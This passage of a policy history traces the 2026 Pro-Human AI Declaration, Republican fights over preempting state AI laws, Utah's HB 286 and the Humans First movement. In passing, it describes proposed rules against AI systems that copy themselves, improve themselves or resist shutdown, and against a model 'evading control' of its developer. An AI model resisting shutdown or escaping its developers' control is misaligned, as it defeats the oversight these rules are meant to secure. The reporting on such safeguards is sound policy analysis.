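These gaps may not matter much for Tegmark's purpose. He told Beck that the goal was to show worried people they were "not crazy" and not alone, and he told O'Brien that he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. A short, vague sentence serves those goals better than a draft treaty. But Bannon's signature doesn't show that he supports any particular law.

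### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute next tried to produce a longer text with a similarly mixed group. About 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans in January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) puts the meeting early in the month, but the Future of Life Institute's event page gives January 26 to 28. The guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it.

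Tegmark issued the invitations himself. He had already tried the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan, which Joe Allen attended, and had spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. She could not come to New Orleans but helped draft the document. The institute also employed staff for this work, including a moral theologian as liaison to American religious groups and an organiser for the unions.

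Its event page lists 100 names, including staff of the institute and of the firm that ran the event. The list shows whom the organisers expected but does not prove who attended. Only four of those listed worked for plainly conservative political organisations: Allen, two researchers from the Heritage Foundation and the executive editor of the journal *American Affairs*. Far more were from safety groups, progressive organisations, unions and children's advocacy groups. Bannon and Beck, whose names later gave the declaration much of its reputation for breadth, are not listed.

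The institute invited no one from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because corporate views had come to dominate other conferences through size and money. This was a change from 2017, when the institute gathered more than 100 people at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for AI research, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute and now runs it, told Nguyen that former colleagues now headed companies racing one another. He said the US government was the only body that could have restrained them, but it was backing them instead.

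Richardson, an official of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which signed the resulting declaration, describes the sessions in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre opened by contrasting AI as a tool with a "race to replace" people, and asked for a declaration by the end of the meeting. The participants then discussed who would gain wealth and power from AI, how it would affect human dignity, and whether people would keep their freedom and privacy. They compared the big platforms to feudal manor houses. They also talked about reviving manufacturing and about despair among young men, subjects that would have fit easily into Hawley's speech.

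Allen told Nguyen that he was surprised by how fast people agreed. Even the least popular position won the approval of 94 per cent of those present. This shows that left-wing and right-wing participants could agree, but the organisers had chosen all the participants and left out the people most likely to object.

### The declaration's five themes

The Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026. It has 33 principles under five themes. Some are close to legal rules, while others are so general that almost anyone could accept them. The table gives one of each kind for every theme.

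| Theme | Principles | A demand a law could enforce | A demand hard to turn into law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | Humans choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI companies | AI development creates "authentic value" |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Companies test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts | AI does not supplant family, friendship or faith communities |
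| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI | AI is free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests" |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm | AI companies have no "undue influence" over the rules |

Most of this is new compared with the October statement, whose operative sentence did not cover liability, chatbots or monopolies. The principles on children and on suing companies match what Matthew Raine had asked the Senate for, and Megan Garcia signed the declaration. The principles on monopolies and bailouts address Bannon's question about who controls the country. The left and the right had both been making these demands for years without the safety movement.

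The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes the October statement's demand as one of its 33 principles, but small changes in wording weaken it. Scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, rather than that it "will" be. A careless company could therefore meet the condition if a careful one had shown how to do it safely. The declaration also prohibits superintelligence "until" the conditions are met, which most readers would take to mean that the prohibition then ends. Someone like Johnnie Moore, who thinks the whole enterprise is immoral, conceded more by signing in March than in October, perhaps without noticing.

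The declaration is otherwise stricter and more exact than the statement. It would forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Before anyone developed highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control, an independent body with real power to prohibit them would have to review them. The Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, would let a company release a model that had failed its tests. Under another principle, decisions about AI's role in transforming society require democratic support and not "unilateral corporate or government decree", so the government in the example above could not rely on its own authority alone. The declaration does not specify who would appoint the reviewers, or whether they would be independent of a government that was itself the developer.

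The coalition's breadth is most evident in what the declaration omits. Allen told Nguyen that the meeting quickly agreed AI alone should not run lethal weapons, but the declaration mentions only weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over autonomous weapons in the days before its release. The declaration also does not address whether Congress may override state AI laws, the question that had brought many of these groups together in July 2025. It does not mention China, a treaty or models that anyone can download.

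The Pro-Human AI Declaration says little about jobs. Its preamble warns that machines could replace people in most jobs, but its principles call only for sharing the prosperity AI creates and for democratic support for changes to work. Hawley, by contrast, wanted to reserve occupations for humans. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main American union federation, signed the declaration but attached a statement calling for stronger labour rights, more collective bargaining and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also wrote that AI "does not supersede" the knowledge and experience that many jobs require, whereas the Future of Life Institute fears that it soon will.

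Signing did not mean accepting every line. In the Future of Life Institute's document version, the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble is the institute's alone. Project Liberty's institute noted beside its name that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. When the declaration's site listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories, they included Mustafa Suleyman, who had announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025. Suleyman presumably thinks his team's work would be safe and controllable, and the spirit of the text is loose enough to be compatible with that view.

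### Signatories, polls and advertising

On the right, individual signatories included Bannon, Beck, Kim, Johnnie Moore and Ryan Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. The Institute for Family Studies signed as an organisation. In the institute's release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), its technology director, Michael Toscano, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person". On the left, signatories included the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Progressive Democrats of America and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate. The safety groups that signed included Encode, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI.

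The total of 313 organisations overstates support for the declaration. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes a sports photography website, the San Joaquin River Club and several duplicates. Heritage and the American Civil Liberties Union are not on it, though the event page listed staff from both. Americans for Responsible Innovation is also missing, although Justin Bullock, its vice-president for policy, signed personally. These three groups may not have had political objections, since large organisations often decline to endorse long lists of principles.

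The institute published polls with both texts. In October, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the other 95 per cent included people who wanted various kinds of regulation or had no firm view, so the 64 per cent figure is the better measure of opposition.

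For the declaration, the institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The survey described two broad visions. In the first, humans stay in charge, children are safe, privacy is strong and companies are held accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast, heavy rules are avoided and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80 per cent to 10. Trump voters preferred it by 73 to 14, and 89 per cent of Harris voters chose it. On a separate question, 69 per cent supported prohibiting superintelligence until the conditions were met, 9 per cent disagreed and about a fifth were undecided.

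The questions partly explain the size of these margins. The first vision combined several popular things in one choice, and the published results include no question about what voters would give up, such as earlier cures or a lead over China. Still, the pollsters found no issue on which most Trump voters preferred the industry's side, even though the president took that side. The institute's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its release gave 83 per cent for the most popular principle, while its poll page reports 85 per cent for people's authority to override AI systems.

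The institute also bought advertising. Its "Protect What's Human" campaign, launched on February 9, had a budget of up to $8 million, more than the institute had spent on all media and outreach in 2025. By March the advertisements were running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate elections scheduled for that November. Five days after the declaration, the institute announced that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions, neither of which required him to take a position on superintelligence.

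### Objections to the alliance

People on the left can object that a joint declaration makes Bannon respectable. He had spread the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election, and at NatCon he called for the expulsion of Chinese nationals. A union member whose family the administration wants to deport may not care that Bannon shares their dislike of chatbots. Nguyen interviewed people who had attended or signed, so her report is little help in understanding anyone who refused on these grounds, though she writes that the political tensions in New Orleans never quite disappeared.

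Weingarten answered that her union alone could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety, and that they would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some of her opponents made the same demand. She regarded the coalition as a strategic alliance of political opponents, which leaves her free to fight Bannon over schools. Javorsky kept hearing another answer at the meeting, that people would not have the luxury of debating anything else "if we don't get this thing right". That argument will persuade only people who already believe that AI threatens everything else, and many progressives do not.

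Some on the left distrusted the institute before Bannon became involved. When it published its pause letter in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter raised hypothetical dangers while ignoring present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. The declaration reflects much of their criticism, with one theme each on power, human relationships and corporate responsibility. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive group whose education fund signed, wrote in his biography for the meeting that everyone worried about AI was on the same side, whatever their reason.

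The declaration's demand for overseers with authority to prohibit AI systems is a harder problem for the left. Until 2029 those overseers would presumably answer to Trump's appointees, unless Congress found a way to insulate them, and after that perhaps to a Democrat whom Bannon distrusts just as much. The principle that AI must be free of authoritarian interests does not solve this. If a chatbot refused to say that the 2020 election was stolen, Bannon could cite the declaration's clause on free speech against it, Progressive Democrats of America could cite the clause on reliability in its defence, and the declaration gives no way to choose between them.

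Safety advocates also worried that if their cause became known as Bannon's, Democrats and business Republicans might oppose it out of habit. The institute tried to prevent this by recruiting from both sides at once, so that anyone who objected to Bannon's signature would also find Rice's. This seems to have worked for the documents, but it would be much harder to keep a bill balanced in the same way once one party's leader had denounced it.

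The other worry was that the alliance would dilute the safety advocates' agenda. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed in April that the movement's new allies did not necessarily share its most extreme fears. A legislator could protect children from companion chatbots, require labels on AI-generated pictures and claim to have honoured the declaration without regulating frontier models. Congress was already leaning that way. The GUARD Act cleared its committee unanimously eight weeks after the declaration appeared, while the Risk Evaluation Act did not advance. Safety advocates can cite the superintelligence clause to such a legislator, but parents and unions that have got what they wanted may not keep pressing for it.

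Those who think a mass base is necessary reply that appeals from experts had already failed. None of the major companies heeded the 2023 pause letter, and Musk, its most prominent signatory, was founding an AI company at the time. Tegmark told O'Brien that the argument had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" until then. Supporters of a mass base argue that if the companies will not stop and the White House backs them, only voters can stop them, and superintelligence is few voters' first concern. On this view, a movement with millions of supporters that gives superintelligence one clause in 33 is more useful than one with a few thousand supporters that talks about nothing else. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that people who joined because of the other clauses would also turn out for that one.

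Allen doubted that the institute could create such a movement. He told Nguyen that no amount of "social engineering, or money, or media" would do it, and that a declaration could at best inspire one. Critics later accused Humans First, the group he had just joined, of being that kind of engineered campaign. As a charity, the institute also cannot endorse candidates. It could show senators in five states that voters disliked the AI industry, but another group would have to convince them that they could lose their seats over it.

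## November 2025 to June 2026: Republicans divided over Trump's effort to block state AI laws

Trump said nothing in public when the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws, so Republicans could oppose the ban without opposing him. On November 18, 2025, he complained on Truth Social of "overregulation by the States" and called for "one Federal Standard", as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports. He wrote that without a single standard, "China will easily catch us" in the AI race, as quoted in FeedBagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. Republicans who wanted states to keep regulating AI now had to contradict him.

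### The defence bill

House Republican leaders tried to put preemption, a federal override of state laws, into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress always passes. Trump had asked them to, according to *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025). They also considered adding rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). Those rules would have met part of Blackburn's July demand that Congress pass children's safety and privacy laws before overriding the states.

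On *War Room*, Bannon attacked the plan to block state AI laws. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* quotes his complaint that its backers wanted to pass it "in the dark of night" without a discussion. DeSantis wrote that preemption "takes away our sovereignty" and that hiding it in a defence bill insulted voters. Hawley was among the Republicans who objected at once, according to a report in The Hill reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025).

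Greene repeated her argument from the summer in a post quoted by The Washington Stand: "Federalism must be preserved." But StateScoop noted that she had already fallen out with Trump over foreign policy and his handling of the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, and that same month she announced that she would resign from Congress. Her opposition is therefore poor evidence of what a loyal Republican would be willing to risk.

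Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had led the governors' letter in June, changed her tone more than her position. That month she had told The Daily Signal that the budget bill "can't include a provision that strips states of their right to regulate AI". When the proposal to block state AI laws returned, her office told the same outlet that she "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance". Bloomberg Government still counted her, with DeSantis and Spencer Cox of Utah, among the governors criticising the White House push.

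State lawmakers wrote to Congress again in November 2025, with fewer Republicans and more Democrats signing than in June. The June letter had 130 Republican and 129 Democratic signatories. The November letter had 103 Republicans and 176 Democrats, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, though the party figures in that article add up to 280, not the 290 in its headline. Trump's intervention probably explains some of the change, but the November letter also went out on short notice in a holiday week.

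On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the clause and that its supporters were looking at other places (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. It is hard to say how much the Republican opposition mattered, because a defence bill, unlike the budget package, normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and most Democrats were against the clause. Leaders dropped the clause before any vote, so no Republican in Congress had to go on record against the president.

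Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, moved closer to Trump's position. In December she outlined the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create one federal rulebook for AI and protect children and performers. This was not a complete reversal, because in July she had set a condition for preemption rather than ruling it out.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so he put legal and financial pressure on states with AI laws. The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Cruz had tried to use broadband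 grants the same way in June 2025.

The order also called for a proposed federal law that would leave state child-safety laws alone. The only state the order named was Colorado, which has a Democratic governor. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

Blackburn had removed the ban in July with an amendment, but senators had no comparable way to undo an executive order. Republicans in state capitals now had to decide whether to defy Trump, and the White House could single out one bill and call its sponsor.

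DeSantis wanted Florida to pass what he called an AI Bill of Rights. The state Senate approved it in early March 2026, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws and would not bring the bill to the floor (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Term limits barred DeSantis from running for governor again, which left him free to criticise Washington, but he could not make his own party's legislators vote on the bill.

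### What Utah's HB 286 required

Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had spoken against the ten-year ban, introduced HB 286 in the Utah House in January 2026. The bill drew on both halves of the alliance. According to his announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he wrote it with extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups.

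The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) covered companies that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act. Most duties applied only to those with annual revenue of $500 million or more, which would have had to publish a public safety plan explaining how they judged whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduced the risk and used outside assessors. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The causes it listed included help with biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading control" of its developer or user.

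A company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors would also have needed a child protection plan. Before releasing a new model, it would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments. It would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or to the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Employees who raised concerns would have gained legal protection against retaliation.

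If a company covered by the bill had found in testing that a new model could break into hospital computers without human help, it would have had to publish a summary of the finding and its response, but it could then have released the model. If the company had later learned that its chatbot had encouraged a boy to harm himself and hadn't reported it, the state could have sued for at most $1 million for a first violation and at most $3 million for each later one. Hawley's bill, by contrast, would fine a company at least $1 million for every day it refused to cooperate.

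HB 286 was stricter than Hawley's bill on models that a company uses only internally. Hawley's bar on deployment doesn't apply to them, while Fiefia wanted companies to report every three months on the catastrophic risks of using them. Safety advocates have long worried about internal use, because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it to the public.

In public, Fiefia talked mainly about children. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that he told the House about Adam Raine and said that OpenAI, to beat a competitor, had rushed out the chatbot Adam used. On January 27, a House committee recommended the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

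### The White House memo

White House officials spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs put its opposition in writing. The White House's one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) says the office is "categorically opposed" to the bill and considers it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

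Officials sent the memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, although the bill was still in the House. Cullimore had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws. In 2025 he signed a letter that Fiefia organised against the federal moratorium (KSL, *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*), as did Mike Schultz, the speaker of the Utah House (FOX 13).

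The memo gave no reasons. The administration's general case against state AI laws cited 50 sets of state rules and competition with China. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, said the White House had raised national security, but he did not explain how it applied to the bill. Schultz told reporters that he could "understand some of the concerns" about states writing national security matters into their own laws.

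The text of HB 286 gives little support to the security objection. The bill excluded lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything whose publication would harm national security. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies thought the objection was inconsistent and told NPR that "they want it both ways," since Sacks had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China.

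Sacks had a better argument against Utah's HB 286, which was that it resembled a California law he had already criticised. If a conservative state copied California, the two could set a national standard before Congress wrote one. But the resemblance weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company that had written a safety plan for California could probably have published much the same plan in Utah. The bill also let the state accept alternative ways of complying if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules.

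Some Utah Republicans distinguished instead between regulating how people use AI and regulating how companies develop it. Cullimore had made that distinction in 2025 when he defended Utah's laws against the moratorium. Fiefia said that his bill did not regulate development, because it asked companies only to "tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe" and to report incidents (quoted by Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). This was true of the child protection plan, but a company that had to assess and reduce the danger of losing control of its model would have had to change how it developed the model, at least slightly.

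### How the bill died

There are conflicting accounts of how the bill ended. Utah Public Radio says that the White House sent its statement days before the House set the bill aside. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the bill died in the state Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia himself described withdrawing it.

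The dated list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the Utah House "circled" HB 286 on February 5, postponing debate but keeping the bill on its calendar. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, made the motion. This was a week before the memo but about when the White House calls began. The House sent the bill to its Rules Committee on March 3 and struck its enacting clause on March 6, the last day of the session, which is how Utah disposes of bills that have not passed. HB 286 therefore died in the House without a floor vote. The list shows no withdrawal, although Fiefia may have stopped asking for a vote once he knew he would not get one.

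The mistake about the Senate probably comes from Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, on companion chatbots, which passed the House 68–1 but failed in the Senate on March 5 by 12 votes to 15 (PRIA (2026)). Schultz had promised to move HB 438 forward, and the White House memo did not mention it. Its defeat shows that Utah's senators could reject an AI bill without a White House memo against it, so the memo may not be what stopped HB 286. Still, HB 286 had come out of committee without an opposing vote. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

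### Blaming the president's staff

Cox said in Washington that regulation "should be left to the states" and that he would get involved once a company sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". On March 3 more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They wrote that they were "deeply concerned by the work of officials" and that state action was consistent with the president's goals.

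Most critics blamed Trump's advisers or the White House rather than Trump himself. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, blamed "unelected officials in DC". Supporters of the Utah bill paid for billboards against Sacks. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, accused the White House of breaking its compromise with conservative states. Fiefia was gentler, telling KUER that he saw the memo as the start of "a future partnership". Blaming advisers let Republicans oppose the policy while still supporting Trump, but it gave him no reason to change the policy, since nobody threatened to hold him responsible for it.

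### Fiefia's primary

Fiefia was also running for the state Senate that year against the Republican incumbent, Dan McCay. He won the June 23 primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088 (69.5 per cent to 30.5), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). The totals don't show whether voters were rewarding him for standing up to the White House over AI.

Accounts of the campaign mostly give other reasons for the result. In *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), in The Salt Lake Tribune, McCay blamed petrol and grocery prices and general anger at incumbents. He also thought he had been hurt by sponsoring a bill that gave about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. Spencer Stokes, a political consultant, said McCay had lost conservatives when he pushed to change the state flag. Damon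 Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, also mentioned the flag and said Fiefia was young, energetic and popular in the part of the district he already represented (KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026)).

Fiefia said that the issues he heard about most were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. Only the last was related to his bills, and McCay had played no known part in stopping HB 286, which never reached McCay's chamber. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and easily win a Republican primary with about 10,000 voters in a conservative state, but not that the defiance won him votes.

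AI did help decide another race that night. Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate, lost his primary after a board he chairs cleared the way for a huge data centre in Box Elder County. Cann thought Adams would have won comfortably without the data centre. Those voters were angry about water, electricity and politicians who seemed to serve developers. Their complaint was close to Bannon's about who controls the country, but it did not involve the danger of a model escaping human control.

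### The letter from 203 state lawmakers

A week before the primary, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter to Congress opposing the Great American AI Act, a draft published on June 4 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft, a forerunner of their FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The signatories came from 42 states and included 98 Republicans, 104 Democrats and one independent, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

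Republicans made up 48 per cent of the signatories, up from 37 per cent in November, though their number fell from 103 to 98. Their share partly recovered because far fewer Democrats signed. The number of Republicans who signed such letters fell by about a quarter from June 2025 to June 2026, mostly in the month when Trump first took a side. The later memo to Utah, lawsuits and threats to broadband money seem to have deterred few of those who remained.

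The list published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which helped write and organise the letter, includes seven Utah lawmakers and nobody from Florida. Schultz, Cullimore and McKell did not sign, although two of them had signed Fiefia's letter the year before, when Trump had not yet taken up the issue himself.

The letter mentions children, artists, data centres, privacy and "new cyber risks". It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control, although the group that organised it exists partly to prevent both. Omitting them was probably a sensible way to build a coalition, but it left out the hardest part of the choice. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Steinhauser of the Alliance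 for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because it would override the states. A safety advocate who cared only about frontier models might have accepted that bargain, but the states' power to act mattered most to a legislator like Fiefia.

Republicans who opposed Trump suffered limited political harm. Hawley had won a new six-year term in 2024, Bannon held no office and DeSantis was finishing his last term, so Trump could do little to any of them through voters in 2026. Fiefia got his Senate seat and DeSantis kept his reputation for independence, but neither of their bills became law. Republican leaders in both states could stop a bill by leaving it off the calendar, without having to vote for Trump's policy.

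Fiefia told a Washington panel on December 1 that he would bring his bill back in the coming session. He said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division would give the federal government responsibility for the half of HB 286 that safety advocates valued most. He said he was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months.

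## March to October 2026: Humans First and the dispute over its origins and funding

State lawmakers who resisted Trump on AI in early 2026 had few organised voters supporting them, so party leaders could shelve their bills with little political risk. Joe Allen left *War Room* after five years to help build a movement that might provide that support. His group, Humans First, soon faced questions about who funded it.

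### A safety group's project

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of how the group began. The newsletter discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so the newsletter has a stake in the dispute. By Allen's account, he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, in 2025, and they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague at the Center, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its first organisers, told NBC News for *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center had incubated the group and given it an initial loan. Humans First was to repay the loan after raising donations from individuals.

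Allen did not share the main fear of the Center, which had warned of extinction in 2023 and was now helping to build a movement with him. He told Transformer that he had never been convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, but that the warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to start a social movement.

Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement. Amy Kremer directed its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, directed its progressive wing. The group began in Florida, where Kremer led supporters to the office of Daniel Perez, the House speaker, to demand a vote on DeSantis's AI bill. It held nine town halls in its first weeks, according to Spitfire News, and asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, and from anyone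 who had invested more than $150 million in them.

At a town hall in a Manhattan church that month, Spitfire News found an audience that leaned liberal and three speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Allen sat in a back corner. The speakers mentioned their support for the Florida bill only briefly, when taking questions. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay on X describing Humans First as a front for effective altruists. His post received more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

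### Why the two wings separated

About a month later, in April, Humans First announced that Kremer would be its chair and that it would now organise only conservatives. The Dossier quotes the release as saying that the progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization".

Kremer gave a practical reason in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She called the joint movement "a great idea" that could not work because the left and the right use different words and organise differently. She told Transformer that activists must trust the people they work with, and that conservatives would not trust a group tied to Harris supporters. In Transformer's view, the attacks from Sacks and others also played a significant role, because Trump listened to several of the critics and distrusts groups friendly with Democrats.

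The two explanations are compatible. The New York meeting supports Kremer's, since a conservative visitor would have felt out of place, and the attacks made that problem more damaging. The Future of Life Institute had avoided the difficulty because its Pro-Human AI Declaration asked people only for a signature, which both Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck could give. A membership group, however, has to recruit, raise money and choose what to say every day.

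Allen left because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement. McCoy helped with the spin-out and then left too, and by August the progressive group was still not fully separate. Kremer hired advisers and staff who had been active in Trump's movement. Cathy Latham, the new Texas director, had signed the alternate electoral ballots claiming that Trump won Georgia in 2020. Chris Barron, who handled communications, had spoken for Trump's 2016 campaign on television, and Sarah Makin had advised the president and vice president during Trump's first term.

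Kremer's reasons for joining had little to do with fear of losing control of AI. She told the Washington Examiner about children manipulated by chatbots and adults whom AI had helped to commit crimes or take their own lives. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026), a New York Times report, says she cited the "monster of social media" and the lack of regulation. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, traces her interest to protests over data centres in 2024. She also said that a year earlier she would not have believed she would be doing this work.

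### The letter of May 2026

Humans First sent Trump a letter on May 15 and published it on May 18. In it, more than 60 of his allies asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, they likened the most powerful models to nuclear systems and aircraft, which the government already controls, and praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership".

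Bannon signed, as did Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a conservative political committee, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists two people who worked for AI safety organisations, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Geoffrey Miller, who had argued with Palantir's Shyam Sankar at NatCon, signed too. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that around three dozen signatories were church leaders, which is more than half of the list.

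The letter's demand went further than Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act, which did not require government approval. The signatories wanted the government to be able to refuse the release of a new model that could break into a hospital's computers without human help. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level". On this point the populists were asking for what many safety advocates had wanted since 2023.

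The signatories gave narrower reasons. Gizmodo quotes them as listing serious risks to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, election integrity, biosecurity and national defence. A malicious person could threaten all of these with an obedient model. A signatory could therefore support government approval without believing that a model might pursue its own goals, and would have less reason to object if the government itself ran the dangerous model.

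When the letter appeared, the White House was already considering several ways to tighten AI oversight, but Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that Raw Story describes as pared back. It relied on a voluntary framework that the administration did not publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, was still asking for the framework's release and objected to a "confidential process" that gave the government priority access to frontier models.

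Kremer claimed the order as a win. Testing did become federal policy in some form, and her coalition had argued with Sacks over how strictly to regulate models' hacking abilities. But the order omitted the letter's two central demands, that testing be mandatory and that models require approval. The White House had begun its review before the letter arrived, so it is hard to establish how much the letter influenced the order.

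The government then held some models back without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials could therefore block the hospital-hacking model, but companies had no published standard for what would count as too dangerous, and outsiders had no way to check the decision. Bannon had complained in January that AI lacked transparency and accountability, and this arrangement did not provide them.

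### Data centres and the protests of July 18

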